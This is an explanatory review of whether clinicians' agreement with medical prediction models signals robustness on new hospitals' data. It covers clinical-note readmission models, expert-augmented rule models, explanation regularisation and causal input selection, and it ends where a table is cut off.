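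The two models may also have received different parts of the notes. Models like BioClinicalBERT accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and discharge summaries are usually longer. They averaged 1,623 tokens in *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (2026), which used MIMIC-III patients with kidney failure. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) reports that the disposition is usually near the end. In later work on readmission, many of the same researchers cut notes off at 512 tokens. If they did so here too, BioClinicalBERT never received the disposition line of a typical note, while XGBoost counted the words of the whole note. The gap between 1st and 21st place for "expired" would then reflect the difference in input more than what each model had learned.

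Rerunning the test without the affected patients could settle the matter. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* did this for patients discharged to hospice. That destination nearly reveals the study's outcome, death within 90 days, since 103 of the 121 lung cancer patients discharged to hospice died in that period. The study kept these patients in its main analysis, because the destination is known at discharge, and removed them in a second analysis. Keeping the sign of the sensitivity score would also help. If XGBoost's predicted risk rises when another word replaces "expired", the model has been using "expired" as evidence that the patient will not be readmitted.

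### "Chemotherapy" and "increase"

Clinicians ranked "chemotherapy" as the most important word, while BioClinicalBERT ranked it 15th and XGBoost 25th. The right rank depends on which returns count as readmissions. Chemotherapy patients often come back for their next round of treatment, and the study's label doesn't distinguish planned returns from unplanned ones. *ClinicalBERT* labelled returns for scheduled appointments as negative to model unexpected readmissions. That labelling would make "chemotherapy" a weaker predictor of readmission, or even a predictor of no readmission.

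MIMIC-III covers patients admitted to critical care, so a planned stay on an ordinary cancer ward would normally not appear in it as a readmission. Clinicians thinking of ordinary hospital practice could be right about the word in general, even if the lower weight the models give it is correct for these records. A model can therefore differ from clinicians because of a quirk of the records, because it relies on a spurious cue, or because clinicians overlooked something.

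"Increase" is the study's best candidate for a spurious word. XGBoost ranked it 4th and BioClinicalBERT 48th, and clinicians gave it low importance. Cao and colleagues suggest that the language model benefits from context. Rising blood pressure may be dangerous for a patient with heart trouble but a sign of recovery for a patient whose pressure was too low, and word counts cannot distinguish the two cases. Their explanation accounts for why "increase" would be an unreliable cue, but not for why XGBoost ranked it so high.

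It may be useful because of where it appears in the note. Notes for patients who go home contain medication lists and instructions, where words such as "prescribed", "mg" and "increase" may be common. XGBoost ranked all three among its top 11. If the data included patients who died in the hospital, such words could partly indicate that a patient left alive. This is a guess, and testing it would require knowing the direction of each word's effect and training a model without the patients who died.

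Removing "increase" from the list raises XGBoost's correlation with clinicians only from 0.126 to 0.151. The few words that Cao and colleagues discuss therefore account for little of XGBoost's low agreement, which comes from the ranking as a whole.

### The test on New York notes

Cao and colleagues tested whether the model with lower agreement was less robust by applying both models, without further training, to 45,120 notes from all clinical departments of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. In this dataset, 10.67% of the patients were readmitted.

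| | BioClinicalBERT | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with clinicians | 0.5754 | 0.1259 |
| AUROC, Boston notes | 0.6995 | 0.7150 |
| AUROC, New York notes | 0.633 | 0.605 |
| Shift gap | 0.0665 | 0.11 |

BioClinicalBERT had both the smaller shift gap and the higher out-of-distribution performance, so it was more robust under either meaning of the term. The difference of 0.028 is unlikely to be due to which patients were sampled, because the New York set contains about 4,800 readmissions, which brings the standard error of each AUROC down to about 0.005. However, the study does not report how much results on these notes varied across training runs, and D'Amour and colleagues found that this variation can be much larger on shifted data.

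Cao and colleagues say that the result "partially verifies" their measure, which is a fair description. The study compared only two models, so a measure with no value would pick the one that does better on the new notes half the time. The interpretation is also flexible. If XGBoost had done better in New York, its disagreement with clinicians could have been taken as a sign that the clinicians had overlooked something.

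The models also differ in important ways besides their agreement with clinicians. BioClinicalBERT uses word order and was pretrained on a large body of biomedical text, whereas XGBoost learned only from the Boston training notes. Either advantage could help BioClinicalBERT at a new hospital, regardless of how it ranks the 49 words. A cleaner comparison would use models of the same type that differ in how much they agree with clinicians.

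Later results from the same hospital system illustrate this concern. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained readmission models on notes from NYU Langone. Their language model, NYUTron, reached an AUROC of 0.799. Language models that had first learned from general or biomedical text, without clinical notes, reached about 0.77 after the same training. XGBoost with tf-idf weights was 12.8% behind NYUTron, which puts it at about 0.67 if the figure is in percentage points or 0.71 if it is a proportion. Word counts are thus a weaker basis for prediction in New York even when the model is trained on New York notes and does not have to transfer from elsewhere.

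Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing a transferred model with one trained on the new data, and these scores allow a rough version of that check. XGBoost's 0.605 is 7 to 10 points below what models of its type can reach in New York, and BioClinicalBERT's 0.633 is about 14 points below the 0.77 of similar language models. By this measure, the language model lost more in transfer. The comparison is loose, because Jiang and colleagues had about ten times as many training notes and tested on different patients, and more data may help language models more. Still, it means XGBoost's larger fall in score is not good evidence that it relied more on spurious words.

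The change of patients could also account for part of the fall. Deaths are presumably much rarer across all departments than in intensive care. A model that gained up to three points of AUROC by recognising dead patients in Boston would lose most of that gain in New York, even though "expired" meant the same in both places. If XGBoost received the disposition line and BioClinicalBERT mostly did not, this loss alone would widen the difference between their shift gaps.

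### Later work

The study appears to have no published replication. Jiang and colleagues, whose paper shares most of the study's authors, mention the measure as ongoing work on detecting bias and unexpected failures, but report no agreement scores for NYUTron. Their physicians' review of 100 readmissions is relevant to "chemotherapy". The model gave planned readmissions an average probability of 82%, compared with 32% for unplanned ones, so much of a readmission model's success can come from predicting returns that the hospital had already scheduled.

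Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, took a related approach that avoids rating words in isolation. They rewrote descriptions of medical cases by changing the patient's gender or making the tone more emotional or more uncertain. Physicians and five language models then judged the same edited cases, deciding whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. This let the researchers compare how an edit affected the physicians and the models.

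GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the original cases, scoring 91.7% compared with the physicians' 90.5%, but it lost about 10 points when the tone became more colourful. Gourabathina and colleagues also separately analysed the cases where the physicians' majority judgement stayed the same after the edit. In these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while the models lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points. This selection partly guarantees that physicians look stable, but the differences between models are still informative. MedGemma-27B lost the least, so its stability was closest to the physicians', but it was the least accurate model on the original cases.

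## Have clinicians' disagreements with a model exposed real faults?

The readmission study found some suspicious words but did not confirm that any of them harmed predictions. Models that use structured records, such as diagnoses and laboratory values, provide clearer cases because researchers have traced some disagreements to their cause in the data.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each feature. The project also tested a less accurate system that produced readable rules,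 one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A model used to decide on admission would have favored sending patients with asthma home, without the care that had kept their death rate low.

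Testing the model at a second hospital might not have revealed the problem. Suppose that 6% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% without it. A model that puts their risk at 6% is accurate at every hospital that gives them intensive care, and becomes wrong only when doctors withhold that care because of its prediction. Expert agreement is supposed to predict a different fault, poor performance on new data, where this model's AUROC could hold up. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana calls the original model correct for insurers, who only need to know how patients fare under current care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

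The project's researchers rejected the neural networks. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without that feature, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight for asthma.

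Caruana and colleagues later used 14,199 of the project's patients to train and test a model that is accurate and readable. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect or redraw any of them. Its AUROC was 0.8576, compared with 0.8432 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the patients with lung disease or past chest pain, like those with asthma, got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it.

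### How expert-augmented machine learning works

The asthma rule came to light because somebody read it and found it odd. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, turned this kind of review into a procedure with seven steps:

1. Train a series of small decision trees, as XGBoost does.
2. Turn each path through a tree into an if-then rule, such as "age over 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10". Every patient either fits a rule or doesn't.
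3. Fit a regression that gives each rule a weight and sets most of the weights to zero, which leaves a manageable number of rules.
4. Show clinicians the typical values and ranges for the patients who fit a rule, next to those for the whole sample. Ask them on a five-point scale whether this subgroup's risk is higher or lower, without revealing the true rate.
5. Rank the rules by the clinicians' average answer and again by the actual outcome rate in each subgroup, then subtract one rank from the other.
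6. Divide the difference by the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers, so that a disagreement counts for more when the clinicians agree among themselves.
7. Fit the weights again, either shrinking the weights of disputed rules (the soft version) or dropping the most disputed rules altogether (the hard version).

The division in step 6 can reorder the disagreements considerably. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to children on ventilators. For one rule, about children receiving a high concentration of oxygen, the two ranks were only 9 places apart, but the clinicians' answers had a standard deviation of 0.29, so the score was 31. For another rule, the ranks were 22 places apart and the standard deviation was 1.06, so the score was 21.

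In its general form, the procedure chooses the weights c that minimise

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, c₀ + Σₖ cₖrᵢₖ) + λ Σₖ (|ΔRₖ| / SDₖ) |cₖ|

Here rᵢₖ is 1 if patient i fits rule k and 0 otherwise, L measures the prediction error for that patient, ΔRₖ is the difference between the rule's two ranks, and SDₖ is the spread of the clinicians' answers. The number λ sets how much to trust the clinicians. If it is zero, their answers have no effect, and if it is very large, only rules on which the two rankings match exactly keep any weight. A rule with nearly unanimous answers could get an enormous penalty, so the soft version that Gennatas and colleagues tested adds a constant to the denominator, which limits the effect of the spread to 20%.

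### Two faults in a Boston database

Gennatas and colleagues tried the procedure on MIMIC-II, an earlier release of the Boston database that the readmission study used. They predicted death in hospital from 17 variables in 24,508 cases and obtained 126 rules. Fifteen clinicians each judged all the rules, taking about 41 minutes. Death rates rose steadily from the rules the clinicians considered safest to those they considered most dangerous, so their answers were informative overall. Their largest disagreements with the model revealed two problems in the data.

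One disagreement exposed a miscoded variable. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how well a patient responds, and a very low score normally means that the patient is gravely ill. Clinicians therefore rated subgroups with low scores as high-risk, but fewer of these patients died than the clinicians expected. The database gave the lowest possible score to intubated patients, who have a breathing tube in the windpipe and whose responsiveness staff could not assess. Of the 1,236 patients who scored below 8 and were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. The team that maintains the database confirmed that it codes intubated patients this way.

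The other was a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affected both an input and the outcome. The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe, and a high value suggests healthy lungs. Clinicians rated two subgroups with high ratios as safer than the death rates implied. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. About 6% of the patients without a measurement were intubated (breathing through a tube), compared with 60% of those with one.

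Both disputed rules began just above the filled-in value, at about 337 and 342, so they excluded patients whose ratio had not been measured and selected a group that was mostly intubated. Among patients above 337, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The clinicians were right about what a high ratio means in itself, but the model used it largely as a sign of intubation, which the data did not record. Gennatas and colleagues acknowledge that Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan had already noticed that filling in missing values of this ratio could distort predictions, so the problem could also be found without the clinicians' answers.

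Both faults could cause trouble at a hospital that scores intubated patients differently or measures blood oxygen in different circumstances. But a large disagreement did not reliably indicate a fault. Gennatas and colleagues attributed six of the 12 widest gaps to errors by the clinicians, who overestimated the danger of being over 80 when a patient was otherwise in fair condition and underestimated the danger of high urea nitrogen or bilirubin in the blood. The other six gaps involved low coma scores or high oxygen ratios. Dropping all 12 rules would have removed useful predictors along with the artefacts.

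### Judging a subgroup's risk instead of ranking words

These faults would have been hard to find by comparing importance rankings. Gennatas and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and found that the oxygen ratio was its most important variable for predicting death. The ratio also influenced the clinicians' answers most, so a comparison of importance alone would have shown agreement about the variable that contained the hidden confounder. Similarly, a clinician would rank asthma as important in pneumonia, and asthma would also rank as important in a model that treats it as protective. Both faults become visible only when experts state the direction of the effect, which the readmission study's sensitivity scores left out.

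A rule also gives clinicians some of the context that a list of words lacks, because they judge patients of a certain age with a certain blood pressure and coma score. Unlike a correlation over 49 words, each disagreement about a rule points to a particular group of patients whose records someone can look up, which is how the miscoded scores were found.

The two methods also differ in what they compare with the clinicians' view. Digitale and colleagues use a ranking they call the model's, but it orders the rules by how often the outcome occurred in each subgroup of the training data. Because this is a simple count, it doesn't depend on the faithfulness of an attribution method. But it also doesn't show how heavily the model relies on a rule, and a much-disputed rule may carry very little weight in the final prediction.

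Clinicians seem to be better at judging rules than at writing them. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2024), an expert wrote down the conditions under which cancer patients would need an unplanned visit. These conditions caught none of the events recorded among 214 patients. Two oncologists then reviewed seven rules learned by computer from the same data, and considered six reasonable and useful. Their approval is weak evidence of accuracy, though. When Trojan and colleagues learned rules the same way from 85% of the data and tested them on the rest, the rules caught 6 of 32 critical entries and raised 122 false alarms.

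### Results on new patients

If the disputed rules reflect spurious cues, a model without them should do better on new data. Gennatas and colleagues tested this on two datasets. One contained the same patients after the database team regenerated many of the values from the raw records, and the other contained new patients from 2008 to 2012, after the hospital changed its record-keeping software. Dropping the most disputed rules lowered the AUROC on held-out patients from the original data but raised it on both new datasets. However, performance fell when only the 53 least disputed rules remained.

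Models restricted to the less disputed rules also needed about 400 training patients to reach their best performance on the new data, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules. The results are encouraging, but the paper plots the gains in AUROC without stating their size, and all the patients came from one hospital. The regenerated records are also an especially favourable test, because they test for errors in how the database recorded its variables, which the clinicians had been good at spotting.

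Digitale and colleagues, whose team included Gennatas, tested the method on a second unit. They predicted whether a child in intensive care would be successfully extubated 12 hours later, meaning that staff had removed the breathing tube and did not have to put it back within 48 hours. The data covered 1,436 intubations at two children's hospitals in the same academic health system. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists judged the 46 rules of a model trained at one of the hospitals. Their average answers accounted for 66% of the variation in success rates between the rules (R² = 0.66), so the experts and the data mostly agreed.

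The table compares the original model with seven versions that used the clinicians' answers. The first unit's test patients came from a later period than its training patients.

| Model | AUROC, first unit | AUROC, second unit | Shift gap | Gain in second unit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8171 | 0.7912 | 0.026 | – |
| Disputed rules shrunk | 0.8123 | 0.7957 | 0.017 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
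| 1 rule dropped | 0.8142 | 0.7970 | 0.017 | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.8144 | 0.7986 | 0.016 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.8130 | 0.7971 | 0.016 | 0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.8096 | 0.7967 | 0.013 | 0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 10 rules dropped | 0.8081 | 0.7945 | 0.014 | 0.003 (−0.003 to 0.010) |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.8084 | 0.7956 | 0.013 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

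All seven versions did better than the original in the second unit, but the gains were tiny. Even the best version put only about 7 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order, and Digitale and colleagues say a difference this small is unlikely to matter clinically. The interval may also be too narrow. The second unit contributed many four-hour periods from only 238 patients, and if the calculation treated these periods as independent, it understated the uncertainty.

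The headline figure of 0.007 comes from the best of the seven versions, and there was no separate dataset for choosing between them. That version also had the highest AUROC of the seven in the first unit, so choosing it was not simply a matter of luck in the second unit. But the original model did even better in the first unit, and a developer with only that unit's data would have kept it. Gennatas and colleagues similarly note that, given enough data, tuning λ on patients like those in the training set will set it to zero and discard the clinicians' answers.

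The shift gaps make the method look more effective than it is. The version without 11 rules has one of the smallest gaps, but about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap comes from its lower score in the first unit. It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to the clinicians, because the weights in all seven versions were refitted with a different kind of penalty from the original's, and the comparison doesn't include a model refitted this way with all 46 rules and no expert input.

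Removing the single most disputed rule produced most of the gain. This rule described children who had been on a ventilator for exactly 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than average and had not recently been recorded as ineligible for a trial of breathing on their own. In the training data, none of these children was successfully extubated 12 hours later, the lowest rate of any rule, but the clinicians ranked their chances fourth highest of the 46 rules. The rule failed on new data, where the success rate was 20% among the first unit's later patients and 40% in the second unit.

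The clinicians may have been right for the wrong reason. Digitale and colleagues suspect that some of them took "12 hours" to mean that a child was ready to come off the ventilator after only 12 hours, when it meant only that the child was still on the ventilator. A rate of exactly zero is also suspicious in itself. If the true rate had been 20% throughout, a group of 20 children would have had no successes only about 1% of the time, so either the group was very small or something changed after the training period. A developer could have checked the group's size without consulting any clinicians.

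Digitale and colleagues found no major errors in their data, and they think the clinicians may have given too much weight to long intubation in two other disputed rules. Some of the clinicians' knowledge may also have been specific to the units they worked in. The outcome counted every child whom staff did not try to extubate as a failure, so the model mainly predicted when staff would choose to remove the tube. The clinicians who judged the rules worked in one or both of the two units, and some may have known the second unit's practices. Clinicians from elsewhere might not have improved the model as much.

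In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on a much bigger change of setting. They used data from 1,702 intensive care patients in Guangzhou, China, to develop a system that warns of failing circulation or breathing, then ran it on data from 4,177 patients in Boston. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest and cut them to 389 by statistical selection. Three clinicians scored these for plausibility, and the team dropped rules that were both implausible and among the least accurate, leaving 180. A panel of 15 clinicians then edited the conditions in the rules, and the team retuned the thresholds.

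Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of events a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In Boston, the final system scored 0.53, while the random forest scored 0.46 at its default threshold and 0.48 at a threshold chosen to maximise F1 on the Guangzhou data. But the final system gave less warning. Its median time between the first correct alarm and the event was 20 minutes, compared with 30 and 40 minutes for the forest at those two thresholds.

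The Guangzhou scores suggest that the clinicians' review accounts for only part of the improvement. The F1 score rose from 0.48 for the forest to 0.52 after the statistical selection, before any clinician had seen a rule, and then to 0.56 after the expert review and retuning. The final system beat the forest by 0.08 in Guangzhou and by 0.05 to 0.07 in Boston. If the clinicians had mainly removed cues peculiar to the Guangzhou hospital, the gain should have been larger in Boston than in Guangzhou.

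## Do models that rely on expert-approved features hold up better on new data?

Dropping disputed rules improved predictions for new patients only slightly. A stronger test is to make a model rely on features that people approve of and then measure how well it performs on new data. Some researchers penalise a model during training when its attributions differ from human rationales. Others delete every input that experts don't consider a cause of the outcome. Few of these experiments involve clinicians and none of the main ones use discharge notes, but they compare many more models than the readmission study did.

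### Penalising a model for departing from human rationales

Explanation regularisation needs training texts that carry both a label and a rationale. While the model trains, an attribution method scores the words of each text, and the training program compares the scores with the rationale. The model then minimises a joint loss:

L_cls(θ) + λ L_expl(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, L_cls is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, L_expl is the distance between the attributions and the rationales, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Suppose a reviewer writes "the film is truly great" and an annotator marks "truly great" as the reason for calling it positive. The target is 0 for the first three words and 0.5 for each of the last two. If the model's attention weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, they differ from the target by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, so the mean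 absolute error is 0.24. With λ at 1, the program adds 0.24 to the classification loss for this text.

Early results were mostly encouraging. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reviews several studies from 2022. In one, models got better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, on both familiar and new kinds of text. Another found less gender bias in hate-speech detection and better transfer to other datasets. A third found accuracy gains of 0.4% to 3% on three tasks, without any change of dataset. The usual explanation was that the models relied more on the words people consider relevant, which is similar to the reasoning for using expert agreement as a proxy for robustness.

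Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested that explanation. They trained a language model to tell positive from negative snippets of film reviews, then ran it on two collections of full film reviews, one of Yelp reviews and one of Amazon reviews of films and television. They repeated each kind of training with 15 random seeds.

Ferreira and colleagues guided three attribution methods, each in a separate model. Top-layer attention uses only the attention weights in the model's last layer, attention rollout combines the weights of all layers, and input-times-gradient multiplies each input by its gradient. The researchers then examined the models with these three methods and three others not used in training, including two variants of DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the layers. If a model really relies more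 on the approved words, the unguided methods should also show this increase.

They also trained models under a stricter condition:

minimise L_cls(θ) subject to L_expl(θ) ≤ b

Under the joint loss, a model can match the rationales poorly if that improves its predictions. The constrained version mostly prevents this by setting the bound b close to the lowest explanation loss a model can reach when trained on that loss alone.

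The table gives plausibility on held-out snippets from the original collection. Plausibility is the probability, in percent, that a method scores a random word from the rationale above a random word outside it, so 50 is chance. The last two columns give F1 scores from 0 to 100, averaged over classes. The scores in the final column are also averaged over the four new collections.

| Training | Plausibility, guided method (unguided model → guided model) | Plausibility, DecompX | F1, original test data | F1, new data |
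|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 58.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Joint, attention rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Joint, input-times-gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, attention rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
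| Constrained, input-times-gradient | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Joint guidance of top-layer attention more than doubled plausibility as measured by the method that guided the training. But plausibility according to DecompX did not change, and the largest change in any of the five other methods was from 59.0 to 64.5. F1 on new data rose by 0.9 points, though this gain is uncertain. Judging by the spread between runs, only the 0.7-point improvement on Yelp exceeds two standard errors. Ferreira and colleagues note that much of the average gain came from having fewer runs that did very badly.

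Joint guidance of attention rollout raised F1 on new data almost as much, but it hardly changed plausibility on any measure. The penalty may stabilize training for reasons unrelated to which words the model uses.

Only the constrained models guided by rollout or input-times-gradient relied more on the approved words according to all six methods, and both did worse on new data. With rollout, F1 fell by about 2 points on Yelp, Amazon and one of the film collections, well outside the noise. The gain in plausibility also only partly carried over to new data. Measured by rollout, plausibility rose from 27.9 to 89.1 on the original snippets, but only from 49.6 to 62.8 on one collection of full film reviews. A model can evidently learn to rely on the words people would mark in one kind of text without learning to find such words in another.

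For the same models, the conclusion depends on how robustness is defined. Without guidance, F1 was 4.2 points lower on the new collections than on the original test data. With constrained rollout it was 3.0 points lower, and the gap shrank on all four collections. The gap shrank because constrained rollout lowered F1 more on the original data (3.3 points) than on the new (2.0). A researcher who looked only at the shift gap would conclude that relying on approved words had made the model more robust.

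### How a model can satisfy the penalty without changing what it uses

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer gives every word a new list of numbers that mixes in information from other words, so by the top layer the list for "great" may contain information about the rest of the review. Attention in the top layer shows which lists the model uses, but not which words the information in them came from.

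Suppose a developer regularises a readmission model in this way, and the training data contain the template phrase "care plan reviewed". The lower layers can copy information about the phrase into the list for "dementia". The top layer can then put its attention on "dementia", which lowers the explanation loss, and still receive the information about the phrase. The prediction would depend on the phrase as much as before.

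Ferreira and colleagues found signs of this when they measured plausibility layer by layer. Guiding the top layer's attention changed plausibility in that layer but barely changed it in the layers below. Rollout is harder to align with the rationales because it takes in every layer, which probably explains why the joint loss barely affected it. The model could match the rationales only by changing how it classified the text, which tended to make its predictions worse, so joint training left the rationales largely unmatched. When they gradually raised λ to 100, the explanation loss eventually fell to its minimum, but the classification loss rose. If the approved words were the best guide to the label, both losses should have fallen.

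They also compared models trained in the same way with different seeds. This is closer to how a hospital would use expert agreement, since it would have several similar models and want to know whether the one that agrees best with people will do best elsewhere. Plausibility did not predict F1 on new data, whether it was measured on the original data or the new data, and neither did F1 on the original data.

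These results come from one pretrained model and one task. Ferreira and colleagues used a rule to derive the rationales from annotators' sentiment ratings of individual phrases. The rationales are not clinicians' judgements, and nobody marked them as reasons for a whole snippet. The constrained models are also an extreme case, and the experiment with λ recorded losses only on the original kind of text. A moderate increase in reliance on approved words might still help on new data.

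### Other experiments with rationales

Training can also favour the approved words without involving an attribution method. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, show the model the rationale by itself, alongside random selections of words from the same text. For the correct label k, the extra loss for one text is:

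−ln( exp(g(r)ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(g(sⱼ)ₖ) )

Here g(r)ₖ is the model's raw score for label k given only the rationale r, and the sum runs over the rationale and the random selections sⱼ. If the rationale scores 2 and two random selections score 0, the fraction is 7.39 / 9.39, or 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. If all three score the same, the fraction is a third and the loss is 1.10. The model can lower this loss only by responding more strongly to the rationale than to other words, so hiding a computation from an attribution method doesn't lower it.

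Resck and colleagues trained series of models, varying the weights on this loss and the ordinary one. They expected accuracy to fall as the weight on rationales grew, because a bare rationale is unlike the full texts the model has to classify. In experiments on hate speech, tweets and film reviews, explanations became much more plausible with little or no loss of performance, a more favourable trade-off than Ferreira and colleagues found under their constraint. This suggests that models can rely somewhat more on approved words without performing much worse, though preserving performance is a weaker result than improving it on new data.

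In the broadest recent comparison, Kamp and colleagues used rationales to guide attention in four language models on 14 versions of tasks drawn from six datasets. The average score improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, but the improvement was consistent in only 10, judging by their bootstrap intervals. These intervals are rough because each combination had only three training runs.

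In one task, Kamp and colleagues trained models to recognise arguments about some topics, such as the minimum wage, and tested them on both those topics and new ones. Guidance multiplied the F1 score of BERT, an older language model, by 1.14 on new topics and by 1.01 on familiar ones. Rationales would produce this pattern if they steered a model away from vocabulary peculiar to a topic, but none of the other three models benefited on new topics. BERT's gain also doesn't show that it relied more on the words people had marked, because the guidance applied only to the last layer's attention, and that method left the lower layers unchanged in the sentiment experiments.

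They also compared two ways of combining annotators' rationales in hate-speech detection. Rationales that included every word any annotator had marked mostly worked better than rationales limited to the words that all of them had marked, so some of the disputed words were evidently useful.

### Restricting the inputs to causes

With structured records, a developer can make sure that a model ignores an input by deleting it. A common view is that developers should keep only the inputs that cause the outcome, because a cause should have the same effect everywhere, whereas a mere correlation may vary between settings.

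Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this on 16 prediction tasks, among them hospital readmission, sepsis, death in hospital and length of stay in intensive care. Each dataset divides into domains, such as different groups of patients, so that a model can train on some and face others for the first time. Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs using published research, official guidance and the advice of a medical practitioner:

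- **Causal:** the input almost certainly affects the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal inputs, plus those that affect the outcome but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- **Anti-causal:** the outcome almost certainly affects the input, and the reverse is hard to argue for.

The selections differ greatly in size, as the medical tasks show.

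| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Length of intensive care stay | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |

For each selection of inputs, they tuned a wide range of learning methods on the original domains, training about 42,000 models in all, and kept the most accurate ones. Within the margin of error, models using every input had the highest accuracy in the new domains on all 16 tasks. Models using the arguably causal selection came next, and were at least as accurate as those using the causal selection on every task.

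The shift gap was not generally smaller with causal inputs either. It was significantly smaller with all inputs than with causal inputs in seven tasks. Causal inputs had the smaller gap only for death in hospital, where the model essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone, much like the useless readmission model with an AUROC of 0.5 everywhere. The gaps with all inputs and with arguably causal inputs were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

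This result is partly due to how few inputs the causal models had. In seven of the 16 tasks, they almost always predicted the majority outcome. Five inputs out of 7,491 are too few to predict well whether a patient in intensive care will die, so the comparison mainly measures how much discarding information worsens predictions. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the discarded inputs would do at another hospital.

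Nastl and Hardt removed inputs one at a time and also tried 500 random selections for each task, to check whether a few mistakes in sorting the inputs could have produced the result. Almost none of these smaller sets beat the full set. The exception was in predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, where models did better in new domains without the input that named the skill being tested. That input is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't favour causal selection.

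In the eight tasks with enough training domains to use them, methods that try to learn stable relations from the data did not improve on standard models that had the arguably causal inputs. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that such methods depend on conditions that nobody can verify with only a few training domains. A hospital that trains a model on its own records has only one training domain.

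### What the guarantee for causal features covers

Nastl and Hardt stress that their results do not contradict the theory, which promises something narrower than better performance at the next hospital. The theorem concerns the worst case:

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

Across all the populations that could arise by altering the inputs, however drastically, each possible model has one where its average loss is highest. This highest loss is smallest for the causal model, provided that the data contain all the direct causes of the outcome and that those causes produce the outcome in the same way everywhere.

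A new hospital's patients are unlikely to be the worst possible population for a model. An input whose link to the outcome weakens there may still improve predictions, like the template phrase that matched the outcome 75% of the time. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal inputs gave the best predictions only when the shift was strong.

Medical records also rarely contain every cause. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse what happens when one is missing. In their example, the outcome Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, but the data record only C₂ and a third quantity, X, which partly reflects C₁:

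Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁ might be the severity of a patient's illness, which nobody recorded, and X a laboratory value. All the causes and noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses only the recorded cause, C₂, predicts Y as C₂ and has a mean squared error of 2, with 1 from C₁ and 1 from the noise. A model that also uses X can estimate C₁ as (X + C₂)/2, which lowers the error to 1.5.

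The table works out what happens to these two models, fitted on undisturbed data, when something changes.

| Change at the new hospital | Error using C₂ only | Error using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
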